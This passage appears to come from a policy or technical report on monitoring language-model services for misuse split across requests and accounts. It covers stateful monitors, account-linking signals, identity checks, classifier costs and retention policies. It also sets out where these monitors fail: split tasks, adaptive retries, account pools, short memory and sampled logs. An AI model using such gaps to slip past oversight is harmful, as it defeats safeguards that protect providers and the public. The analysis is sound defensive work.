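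The proposed defense randomly returns either the model's real answer or an empty one. If the most revealing possible answer would leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, the service gives the real answer one time in ten. Honest users whose requests are covered by this defense get real answers at the same rate, so the service keeps 10% of its usefulness to them.

A cleverer defense could do better, but there is a proven upper bound on how much honest users can learn under any defense that meets the limit. They can learn a lot only if they want to know something different from what the attacker wants, or if the answer would mainly steer the attacker towards harmless conclusions. The electrician still fares badly, because the electrician and the arsonist want the same facts about wiring.

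This theory is hard to apply to a real service. To set the limit, a provider would need to know the worst that any answer could reveal to any attacker, and nobody can calculate that for a large language model. The bound also gives little indication of how much usefulness a well-designed service would lose. It does show that the conflict between safety and usefulness isn't limited to programming tasks or to attackers who need every piece.

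### How realistic the assumptions are

Perfectly unlinkable accounts are probably rare in large automated operations. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, linked accounts using only the times at which requests arrived and answers finished. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the method ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, for several kinds of group. One operator and many strangers therefore often leave different records, so the two situations in the proof are no longer equally plausible. This is consistent with the proof, which already assumes that the monitor has all the timing data.

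Timing reveals that accounts share software, but not what the operator wants, because a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts can produce the same pattern. The method also needs a steady flow of automated requests, so it would probably be of little use against someone who types four questions over a week.

Retries also cost money, because a blocked request can lead to a ban and the attacker then needs a new account. Khilar cites a provider's claim that it often bans copying accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. But according to Anthropic, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts, which suggests that a well-funded operator can absorb such losses. The theory doesn't include the price of new accounts, so we can't use it to calculate how expensive they would have to be to deter a particular attacker.

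Many tasks don't divide as neatly as the theory requires. Of 491 programming tasks that Sun and colleagues screened, only 262 qualified. In the rest, a piece didn't work or the pieces didn't fit together. Programming is also unusually easy to divide, since programmers routinely build software from parts they can test separately. Tasks that depend on practical skill may divide less well. If one necessary piece is recognisably dangerous, a stateless defense can block it.

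The theory assumes that no honest user ever obtains all the pieces of a forbidden task, which makes the monitor's job easier than it would be in practice. A security team might obtain them all in an authorised test, and then even a monitor that could link every account would have to judge the team's purpose.

A free chat service with cheap, quickly opened accounts comes closest to the unfavourable case, because many of its honest users are also newcomers with short histories. A service sold through resellers is also close to it if the provider can't tell each reseller's customers apart. A business service with long-standing customers and a stable label for each employee is much nearer to the favourable case, provided attackers can't get hold of those accounts. The Iranian spyware developer's accounts fall in between, because they were in separate organisations but Anthropic eventually connected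 them. To improve its odds, a provider has to look beyond the requests, for example at payment records or identity checks.

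## How providers link accounts to one person or customer

In addition to the text of an account's requests, a provider has records of who logged in, who paid and where the connection came from. It can compare these records across accounts, but every kind of match can also link unrelated people.

| Signal | What a match suggests | How it can join strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Someone used the same credentials | People share passwords, and thieves steal them |
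| Payment card | The same person or organisation paid | Parents and employers pay for several people |
| Telephone number | The accounts' owners could use the same phone line | Households share numbers, and phone companies reassign old ones |
| Device | The accounts ran on the same computer or phone | Families, schools and libraries share computers |
| Network address | The accounts connected through the same point on the internet | An office or a household often has one address for everybody |
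| Timing | The same software probably runs the accounts | Legitimate companies also spread automated work over several accounts |
| Content | The accounts are working on similar things | Colleagues and classmates ask about the same subjects |

A login is the simplest of these to use. OpenAI says an account is meant only for the person who created it, who may use it on several devices. But a login shows only that someone had the credentials, as in the case of the activist who worked entirely with stolen API keys.

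OpenAI also tracks cards and devices, at least for paying customers. It blocks new purchases or makes the user sign out when too many paid accounts share a card or a device, according to *ChatGPT ждет радикальное обновление*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина. Relatives who trigger the rule by sharing a computer have to contact support. The rule doesn't cover free accounts, the kind the Iranian spyware developer used.

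Network addresses are less reliable, partly because many people use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a shared server. Another Ukrainian report, Минфин's *Владельцы платных подписок ChatGPT теряют доступ к аккаунтам* (2026), notes that the company filtering ChatGPT's traffic may block addresses associated with VPNs, which stops the connection but doesn't close the account. OpenAI also treats logins from unusual places, unknown devices and many simultaneous sessions as suspicious. These are reasonable signs of a stolen account, but someone who travels for work and buys a new laptop will also show the first two.

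### Combining weak signals

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose a provider bans a student who then opens a new account, and 200 current accounts use the university's network address. The address alone gives the provider a 1 in 200 chance of picking the right account. If 1 in 50 of the other accounts also matches the student's type of device, about 4 strangers remain, and the chance rises to 1 in 5. If 1 in 20 of those strangers also asks about the same subjects, an average of 0.2 strangers remain, and the precision is

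1 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 83%.

This calculation assumes that the signals are independent, which they often aren't. If the university gives everyone the same laptop, a matching device adds no evidence. Students on the same course also ask about the same subjects. The calculation also assumes that the banned student came back. If only a quarter of banned users do, precision falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2), or about 56%, and nearly half the bans would hit innocent people.

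*Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a Russian-language report from November, describes a user who said OpenAI had closed their account over a supposed link to an earlier closed account, then rejected their appeal about an hour later. Another user said OpenAI had rejected two appeals within minutes. Users who lose an account also lose their stored conversations. OpenAI had not explained the complaints or said how many people were affected, so outsiders can't tell how many of these bans were mistakes.

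### A second account after a ban

Failing to link two accounts can be far more serious. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, but the shooter had opened another.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the first account in June 2025, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI already had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, including bans for violent activities, but that system missed the second account. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, then gave it to the police.

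The letter cites the failure as a reason to "better prevent attempts to evade our safeguards". The victims' lawyers dispute that the shooter had to evade anything. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), one lawsuit says an OpenAI help article told people with deactivated accounts they could register again immediately with a different email address. Futurism reports that the suits also cite advice about reusing the original address after 30 days.

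OpenAI's help pages have changed since the shooting. In June 2026, one page said that users saw an error about a "deleted or deactivated" account because they had deleted their own accounts, and that they could sign up again after 30 days. By September, OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* said that deactivated accounts have a different recovery process. The older page did not distinguish users who had deleted their accounts from users OpenAI had removed, though this doesn't prove the lawsuit's claim about a separate article.

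OpenAI found the second account once it had a name, so its records probably held something that could have connected the accounts earlier, though the letter doesn't say what. Names are a poor basis for automatic bans because many people can share the same one. But relatively few people lose an account over violence, so a provider could have staff check possible matches for that group. O'Leary promises a similar system that prioritizes the highest-risk offenders. rdnewsNOW reports that OpenAI also promised the Canadian government a report on its new systems for identifying them.

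Linking the accounts might not have prevented the shooting, since OpenAI had already reviewed the first one and decided not to call the police. Lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) allege that the company's investigators recommended calling the police and that its public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies this. O'Leary says the company would report the first account under its current rules.

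Human reviewers can also reverse a ban. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* covers a separate lawsuit over an alleged stalker. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and a human reviewer decided the next day that the suspension was a mistake. Review protects innocent users from automated errors, but reviewers can also lift bans that should have stayed in place.

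### Checking identity

A government document is stronger evidence than any signal in the table. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for organisations, which Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes as a way to unlock OpenAI's advanced models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now lists two kinds of check. Business verification can require a legal name, an address, a registration or tax number and official documents. Identity verification requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI may ask for one or both before it opens certain products or models. It also sometimes asks other users for ID and makes no exceptions, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

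OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. To enforce this, OpenAI or its contractor presumably compares new documents with earlier ones, which would also help recognise a verified user who returns after a ban.

Anthropic has begun similar checks "for a few use cases", according to its page *Identity verification on Claude*. Individuals show a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details. A contractor, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example during an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them. The page is less clear about whether Anthropic may use them to catch returning offenders, because it first limits the data to confirming who someone is, then also allows uses that meet "legal and safety obligations".

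Verifying a customer's identity doesn't show why they want help. A virologist and someone planning an attack may both have valid passports, so sensitive work needs a further check of purpose. OpenAI has a special access programme for life scientists whose beneficial work requires a less restricted service. Exempting approved users from blocking could reduce the harm done by wrongly blocking benign requests. If these users sent half of the matched benign requests that Sun and colleagues' privileged monitor wrongly blocked, the exemption would cut its rate of wrong blocks from 22.3% to about 11%. The protection would then depend on keeping attackers out of the programme and away from approved users' accounts.

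### Whether stronger checks are worth it

Stronger identity checks make repeated attempts harder. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a program that learned from each allowed or blocked request eventually succeeded in 99.4% of attacks, compared with 47.2% for one that used a fixed approach. Learning this way would be much harder if every block put an account at risk and every new account required an ID. The researchers list reliable identity linkage and a cost for new identities among the few measures that could help.

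The effect on large account networks could be even greater. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba. If each identity document could verify only one account, replacing them would take nearly 5,000 people willing to let their documents be used, or as many convincing forgeries. A wealthy company might manage that, but probably not within days.

The checks also shut out legitimate users. Neither company accepts digital IDs or temporary paper ones, and applicants need a camera. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries and territories it supports. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer says that the system rejected a Taiwanese ID because the name was in Chinese and the account was in English, then would not allow another attempt with a passport. This is one person's account, but such a problem is hard to fix because under OpenAI's rules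 nobody can manually override a result. People who fail still keep their existing access.

People who pass an identity check lose some anonymity. A person asking about an illness or a violent partner may not want a passport attached to the conversation, even if the company promises to store the two separately. The documents are also valuable to thieves. TechRadar reported that some Claude users worried about how their data would be stored and used. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* says that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lists templates of facial geometry among the data the company may collect. Users can't change their faces if this data is stolen, as they could change a password.

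Both companies limit these drawbacks by asking for ID only in some situations. This makes sense for a product that is dangerous by itself, but it does much less against split-up misuse, because each part is an ordinary request that an unverified account can make. To prevent this with identity checks, a provider would have to verify nearly everyone who asks ordinary questions, including the person asking about an illness. That seems excessive for a general chat service, though it may be reasonable for a provider's most capable models if attackers need those models for every part.

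### Customers with users of their own

When a provider verifies a company, it learns nothing about the people who use that company's app. OpenAI's safety identifiers, which customers attach as labels for their end users, are meant to let OpenAI block one person instead of the whole company. OpenAI can also send the customer a warning or deactivation notice about a particular identifier so that the customer's staff can investigate.

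OpenAI recommends hashing a username or email address to create the label. A hash function turns the same text into the same scrambled string every time and is hard to reverse. This keeps the address itself out of the request, but if two apps hash an email address the same way, they produce the same label, and OpenAI could in principle connect that person's use of both. It could also hash addresses it already knows and look for matches. A random label avoids both problems, but it can't connect a person's accounts in different apps.

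The label is only as reliable as the customer that assigns it. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and it allows a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in, so such a visitor may look like a new person on every visit. An honest company has a good reason to label its users, because one person's misuse is then less likely to disrupt everybody's access, but a reseller that makes money from banned customers has an incentive not to label them.

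Some developers send requests through a gateway, which passes them on to several model providers. OpenRouter, one such gateway, combines the developer's label for a user with other information into a hashed identity and never forwards the original label. If the developer sends no label, all its users share one identity, and a provider that blocks one user may block them all. Because of the hash, a person would probably have one identity when using an app through OpenRouter and another when using the provider directly. Vercel's gateway also asks for a label without personal information.

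Cloud platforms create a similar gap. When a developer uses a model through a cloud company, that company holds the contract and payment record, and the model's maker may know much less about the developer. The maker would need the cloud company's help to link the developer to an account the maker had banned.

### Linking across companies

A provider can link only the requests it receives. If a person uses two services, each has only part of the record. If the person also runs an open-weight model on their own computer, such as the weak model that combined the answers in Brown and colleagues' 2025 experiments, no provider has a record of those requests.

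Providers can recover some of the missing information by sharing what they find. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda operation, and Anthropic shared technical indicators from copying campaigns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives its members another way to discuss threats.

Shared indicators help only if they mean the same thing in both companies' records. A network address or payment detail might match an account elsewhere, but a label that one app assigned to its own user will not. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly links a customer to a banned account and passes the details on, the customer could lose access to several services, and a successful appeal to the first company wouldn't necessarily restore access to the others.

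## What it costs to store and search past requests

A provider running a stateful defense has to score each request, store a record of it and search earlier records for related ones. Sometimes it also pays for a larger model to judge what the search finds, or for staff to review the flags. Each wrong block wastes a legitimate customer's time and may lead them to leave the provider.

The total cost depends mainly on traffic, so this section uses an imaginary service that receives 1,000 requests a second, or 86.4 million a day. All totals for this service are calculated from published measurements, not reported by a provider.

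### Scoring every request

Stateless defenses also score requests, and providers have published some figures on what this costs. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with weapons of mass destruction, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare that design with three later ones:

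| System | Compute, relative to the first design | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the request and the answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier for everything, a larger one for what it flags | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe for everything, a larger classifier for what it flags | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last two designs save money because the larger classifier runs on only a fraction of the traffic. Suppose the larger classifier costs one unit per exchange. The small classifier costs about a third of a unit and passes about 10% of exchanges to the larger one, so the average cost per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that cost because it runs on every exchange.

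The final design therefore replaces it with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces. On one open model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model of 4 billion parameters. Because the probe needs almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional compute for this system at about 1%.

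Google has also deployed probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of them on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model monitor and more than 10,000 times cheaper. A combined system used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team redesigned them, a concern for agents, whose contexts can become very long.

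Other figures from providers are higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that classifiers for biological weapons accounted for close to 5% of total inference costs (the costs of running the model for users) for some models. He worried that competitors could drop such classifiers to save money, since nothing required companies to keep them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI's system covers many kinds of harm and the company often uses more compute just after a launch. None of these figures separates out the cost of comparing sessions.

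Long conversations raise the cost. Anthropic researchers point out that input makes up the vast majority of the tokens a service processes. Each turn normally resends everything before it, so a conversation of 20 turns that each add 500 tokens sends the service 105,000 tokens, of which only 10,000 are new. A monitor can avoid most of the repeated work by saving its intermediate results.

### Comparing with clusters instead of requests

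The online stateful monitor scores each request, compares it with clusters of earlier material and occasionally calls a judge. Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as

cost = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC.

The notation O(...) shows how the amount of computation grows, ignoring constant factors. The O(1) term is for the ordinary monitor's score, which takes the same amount of computation however much the service has stored. *M* is the number of clusters and *d* is the length of an embedding. Comparing the new embedding with one cluster centre takes about *d* multiplications, so comparing it with all of them takes about *dM*. Sorting the results takes about *M* log *M* steps. *C* is the computation needed to call the judge, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to the judge and 0 if it doesn't.

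Comparing a new request with all *N* earlier ones takes O(*dN*) operations, where *d* is the number of values in each embedding, and clustering everything again takes O(*dN*²). Suppose *d* is 1,000 and the service has stored 1 million requests in 10,000 clusters. Comparing a new request with the cluster centres takes 10 million multiplications, comparing it with every stored request takes 1 billion, and clustering everything again takes about a million billion.

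The saving depends on keeping the number of clusters small. The system opens a new cluster when no existing centre is similar enough to a request, and it merges clusters that keep receiving the same material. In the tests, the amount of stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters. If real traffic is so varied that clusters multiply as fast as requests, the search will still take less computation than a full comparison, but the amount will keep rising. One of the larger tests used 27,200 harmless conversations. Even if each conversation contained ten requests, the imaginary service would receive that many requests in under five minutes, so the tests don't show how many clusters a month of traffic would create.

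About 99% of requests took negligibly longer than with the ordinary monitor. Most of the added delay fell on the other 1%, largely because those requests had to wait for the judge. On the imaginary service, 1% is 10 requests a second, or 864,000 a day. An agent that makes 100 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one long delay if the delays were independent. In practice, the delays probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as security engineers.

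Calling the judge rarely also saves a lot of compute. If a request has 1,000 tokens and the judge reads 30,000 tokens of earlier material, judging every request means processing 30 times as much text as scoring it. Judging 1% of requests adds only 300 tokens per request on average. Liao and colleagues' system calls a judge for every request, but gives it at most five earlier questions to read.

### How much four GPUs can handle

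TwinGate has no judge, but it compares each new request with every stored one. Sun and colleagues ran it on a server with four 40 GB A100 GPUs, which are processors widely used for AI. Two GPUs ran the encoders, which have about 400 million parameters each. The other two each held a database for one of TwinGate's two kinds of embedding.

With 1 million requests stored, the TwinGate server handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of them took less than 300 milliseconds. Guard models with roughly 7 billion parameters handled about 200 a second on the same four GPUs. Users might not notice the delay, because TwinGate can check a request while the main model is still reading it. If the main model finishes reading first, the user waits for the check to finish.

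The team then kept traffic at 1,000 requests a second and filled the database further. Response times hardly changed between 1 million and 6 million stored requests, because the encoders caused most of the delay. At 7 million the GPU ran out of memory, and the 99th-percentile delay jumped to more than 840 milliseconds.

### From 100 minutes to a month

At 1,000 requests a second, 6 million stored requests cover 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. A longer memory needs many more GPUs:

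| Length of memory | Requests to cover | GPUs per database | GPUs per database if it keeps 25% as many entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 6 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 day | 86.4 million | 15 | 4 |
| 7 days | 605 million | 101 | 26 |
| 30 days | 2.59 billion | 432 | 108 |
| 1 year | 31.5 billion | 5,256 | 1,314 |

TwinGate needs two databases, so keeping 30 days of requests without any reduction would take 864 GPUs, plus those that run the encoders. If each GPU rents for $2 an hour, the databases would cost about $1.2 million a month. That is a lot for a small company, but only about 0.05 cents per request.

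The cost per request would rise with traffic. If traffic doubled and the service still kept 30 days of requests, it would run twice as many searches, each over twice as many entries, so the total search work would quadruple.

The provider doesn't have to keep the whole database in GPU memory. The 432 GPUs for one database have about 17 terabytes of memory in total, and a few ordinary hard drives could hold that much data. Software that searches only the most promising parts of the database could keep the rest on cheaper storage, but it may miss the one earlier request that matters. Sun and colleagues say that existing database software can extend TwinGate's capacity, but they don't report its speed or accuracy in such a setup.

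Merging similar entries reduces the storage needed. When TwinGate's database is full, it combines similar past requests into one entry and dates that entry by its most recent match. If it still needs space, it drops the entries that have gone longest without a match. In a test where harmless traffic spaced the parts of each attack as far apart as possible, accuracy fell little when the database could hold 25% as many entries as there were requests, but noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%.

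At 25%, one GPU per database would cover 400 minutes instead of 100. Merging might work better on real traffic, because people repeat each other's questions and the researchers had removed most repetition from their data. But their dataset had only 3.62 million requests, and among billions, more unrelated requests would be close enough to merge by mistake.

### Slow campaigns

Keeping requests for a shorter time costs less and leaves less private material for a thief or a court to obtain. The law may also limit how long a provider can keep them. But a monitor can't connect two requests if the provider deletes the first before the second arrives. If the provider keeps requests for only 100 minutes, someone who works on a project one evening a week looks like a new user every week.

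How long a service needs to store requests depends on the kind of misuse it is trying to detect. The campaigns that copied Claude sent so many requests that even an hour of traffic could have revealed a pattern. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign resumed some operations over several days, so a monitor would have needed several days of requests to connect the earlier work with the later. To connect four questions that one person asks over a month, it would need a month of requests.

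TwinGate's merging helps detect slow campaigns because each new match keeps an entry in storage longer. But common requests get more matches, so they are kept longer than rare ones. If the most revealing part of a harmful project is also the most unusual, it may be among the first to be deleted.

A longer memory can also cause more mistakes, as Brown and colleagues' testers found with old, ambiguous entries. In TwinGate, it would also produce more accidental matches, because the system blocks a request that is too close to any single stored one. If those matches were independent, a store 1,000 times larger would produce about 1,000 times as many. Inherited verdicts would prevent some wrong blocks, because more new requests would nearly repeat an old one that the service had allowed. Still, a provider that stores a month of requests would probably have to require closer matches, and it would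 then miss more attacks.

One compromise is to keep only suspicious requests for a long time. If the service kept the most suspicious 1% for a year, it would store about 315 million requests, which would fill 53 GPUs at the number of requests TwinGate stores per GPU. This could work for the online stateful monitor, which bases its decisions mainly on suspicious entries, but not for TwinGate, which also relies on earlier requests that looked harmless.

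The buffer from the 2025 experiments is smaller still. It holds 30 requests per user, so a million users would need at most 30 million entries, or five GPUs' worth, no matter how long the service ran. It can also cover a project that takes months, provided the attacker's requests all come from one account or from accounts the provider has linked.

### Reviewing flags and paying for mistakes

At TwinGate's false positive rate of about 0.2%, the imaginary service would wrongly flag about 173,000 requests a day, even if the rate didn't rise with a larger store.

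Staff could not review every flag. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 14,400 hours a day, the work of 1,800 people on eight-hour shifts. A team of 20 could review 1,920 flags a day, or one for every 45,000 requests the service receives. Grouping flags by account would help, since a reviewer could assess ten flagged requests from one person together, but most decisions would still have to be automatic.

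OpenAI uses a model called Safety Reasoner for some of this work. The company trained it to match the judgements of human experts. In areas such as biology, it reviews content that small, fast classifiers have selected. It sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait for the result. OpenAI says it can still intervene if the model finds something unsafe, though by then the user may already have read part of the answer.

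If the service blocked every flagged request automatically, chat users could often rephrase the question and carry on. Software agents would have more trouble because they make many requests for each job. If the service wrongly blocked 0.2% of requests and the errors were independent, an agent that made 100 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic's newest classifier system refused 0.05% of requests, some of them presumably correctly. At that rate, the agent would have about a 5% chance of at least one refusal.

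Wrong blocks could easily cost more than the hardware. The service would make about 5.2 million of them a month, and if they cost more than 24 cents each on average, the total would exceed the assumed rent for all 864 GPUs. Handling one complaint to customer support probably costs several times 24 cents, although most people who are blocked won't complain.

A provider might therefore benefit from spending more compute on checking TwinGate's flags. The 173,000 wrong flags amount to two a second, so sending every flag to a large judge model would add little to the cost. The judge could clear people whose requests merely resembled part of an attack, but it could not reliably clear those who had asked for exactly the same help as an attacker.

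## How long providers keep conversations

A monitor can compare a new request only with conversations that the provider still has. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep some conversations for years and others not at all, depending on the product, the contract and the user's settings. The companies change these policies often, so the table gives the date of each source along with the main retention periods. Most entries come from the companies' own pages, such as OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The entries for Google's Gemini chatbot and ChatGPT's Temporary Chats come from Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*, and the entry for Google's cloud platform comes from Business Standard.

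| Kind of conversation | How long the provider keeps it | Date of source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Undated |
| ChatGPT, deleted chats | Up to 30 days after deletion | Undated |
| ChatGPT, Temporary Chats | Generally 30 days | Undated |
| Claude, deleted chats | Up to 30 days after deletion | Undated |
| Claude, chats the user allows for training | Up to 5 years | October 2025 |
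| Claude, flagged chats | Up to 2 years (safety scores 7 years) | 2024 |
| Gemini, with activity saving turned off | Up to 72 hours | Undated |
| Gemini, chats that people have reviewed | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them | Undated |
| OpenAI API, ordinary traffic | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | November 2026 |
| Anthropic API, ordinary traffic | Up to 30 days | November 2025 |
| Anthropic, most capable models | At least 30 days | November 2026 |
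| OpenAI, zero data retention | No prompts or responses, except images of suspected child sexual abuse | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Classifier results; prompts and responses only to comply with the law or combat misuse | Undated |
| Google Cloud, zero data retention | Nothing, if the customer avoids or turns off the features that store data | August 2026 |

The 30-day limits mostly apply to unflagged conversations. OpenAI may keep API logs for longer if the law requires it, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic may keep API conversations for longer to enforce its usage policy. A provider that has already noticed a suspicious account can therefore keep that account's conversations while it investigates. The exact limits for flagged Claude chats come from a 2024 Anthropic page and may have changed since.

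### Keeping data for training and keeping it for safety

Providers can keep conversations even when they promise not to train on them. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it still logs that data to look for abuse. It also stores the chats of ChatGPT users who switch off training. It doesn't train on Temporary Chats, but its staff may review them for abuse.

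Data that a company keeps for training may be of little use to a monitor. Google disconnects Gemini chats from the user's account before people review them, so a monitor can't use the copies Google keeps for three years to trace what one person has asked over time. If that person has turned off activity saving, Google can link at most three days of chats to the account.

Under zero data retention, Anthropic discards the text of conversations but keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It can still see that a customer has set off many warnings, but it has no conversations to give a judge model. This is a serious weakness against misuse spread across sessions, because a request that looked harmless leaves only a low score.

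### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it keeps all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Business Standard dates the rule to July, but Anthropic's page gives 9 June as the effective date.

The first covered models were Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Fable 5, which is on general sale. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly in computer security and biology. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company added version 5.1 of both on 31 August and version 5.2 on 9 November.

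The rule made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats. It affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep their existing terms for older models, but had to accept retention for any traffic to the covered models. A direct customer could turn on retention in one workspace, a separate area for a team or project, without changing its others. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned companies that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated, with no way to opt out.

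Anthropic automatically deletes stored conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations. Automated systems assess them, and a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process. Anthropic gives an automated flag as an example of a reason to open one, so there may be other reasons. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they open a conversation.

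Anthropic says it has the rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It cites attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, and campaigns of espionage and data extortion. In an August 2026 risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It also expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

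The admission makes the safety argument more believable, since Anthropic expected to lose business over the rule. But longer records would also help the company catch competitors who copy its models, a benefit it does not give as a reason.

### What OpenAI and Google promise

On 19 August, about a week after the risk report, OpenAI instead committed to offering zero data retention for its frontier models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which checks for misuse across interactions without showing the content to staff. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that some recent frontier models had come with retention requirements that conflicted with many organisations' security obligations.

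The commitment covers API customers whom OpenAI has approved, but not people with free or paid consumer plans such as ChatGPT Plus and Pro. Even for approved customers, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them and report them as the law requires. It may also store encrypted intermediate results of the model's calculations for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating work.

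OpenAI's API documentation contains a broader exception, which lets the company make a model ineligible for zero data retention for specific customers if it tells them in writing beforehand. OpenAI then keeps their prompts and answers in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and nobody may review the logs unless the law requires it. Unlike the clause that allows staff to review flagged content, this one is not limited to severe risks. The August commitment therefore doesn't guarantee that every approved customer can use every frontier model without retention.

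Private Safety Processing also creates a record. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, says the system writes encrypted prompts and answers to the customer's own storage, where they must stay for 30 days. The system stores only the interactions that a classifier refers or that OpenAI samples. This stores less private material than keeping everything, but it may leave out the harmless-looking parts of a split-up task. If the system sampled one request in ten, and a task had four parts that no classifier referred, the chance that the record would contain at least two of them would be only about 5%.

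Google's version of zero data retention depends on how the customer sets up the service. Google may log prompts in certain circumstances to monitor for abuse. If the customer lets Gemini consult Google Search, Google may store queries derived from the prompts for up to three days. With Google Maps, it can keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Gemini models may hold data in memory for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off. Google promises not to train on customers' data without permission. Unlike Anthropic's approach, Google's has no conditions that depend on how capable the model is, at least among those Business Standard describes.

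### How customers and cloud platforms responded

Some large customers objected to Anthropic's rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own use of the models, and that banks, law firms and healthcare providers had been unable to adopt them. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many businesses accepted the security argument but had trouble letting another company hold their confidential data. They would have to notify their own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storing and auditing the data. Willing also says that storing such data would violate European privacy law. This is probably too general, because that law lets companies use outside firms to process data under certain conditions.

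Cloud customers also worried about where retained data would go, because many of them buy models through a platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) to keep their data there. A post on Hacker News quotes Amazon's announcement of Fable 5, which warned that data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary" once a customer agreed to retention. But Anthropic's retention page now says that data retained through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, stays in AWS. It gives the same assurance for Google's cloud.

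On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a business store conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, while automated systems check them for misuse. The customer's staff review any flags, and Anthropic's staff don't see the conversations. Anthropic said it developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

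OpenAI made its announcement 13 days before Anthropic's, but Anthropic must have started on its system before then. Eight members of an association of large financial companies had spent months working on the design, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Competition may still have affected the timing.

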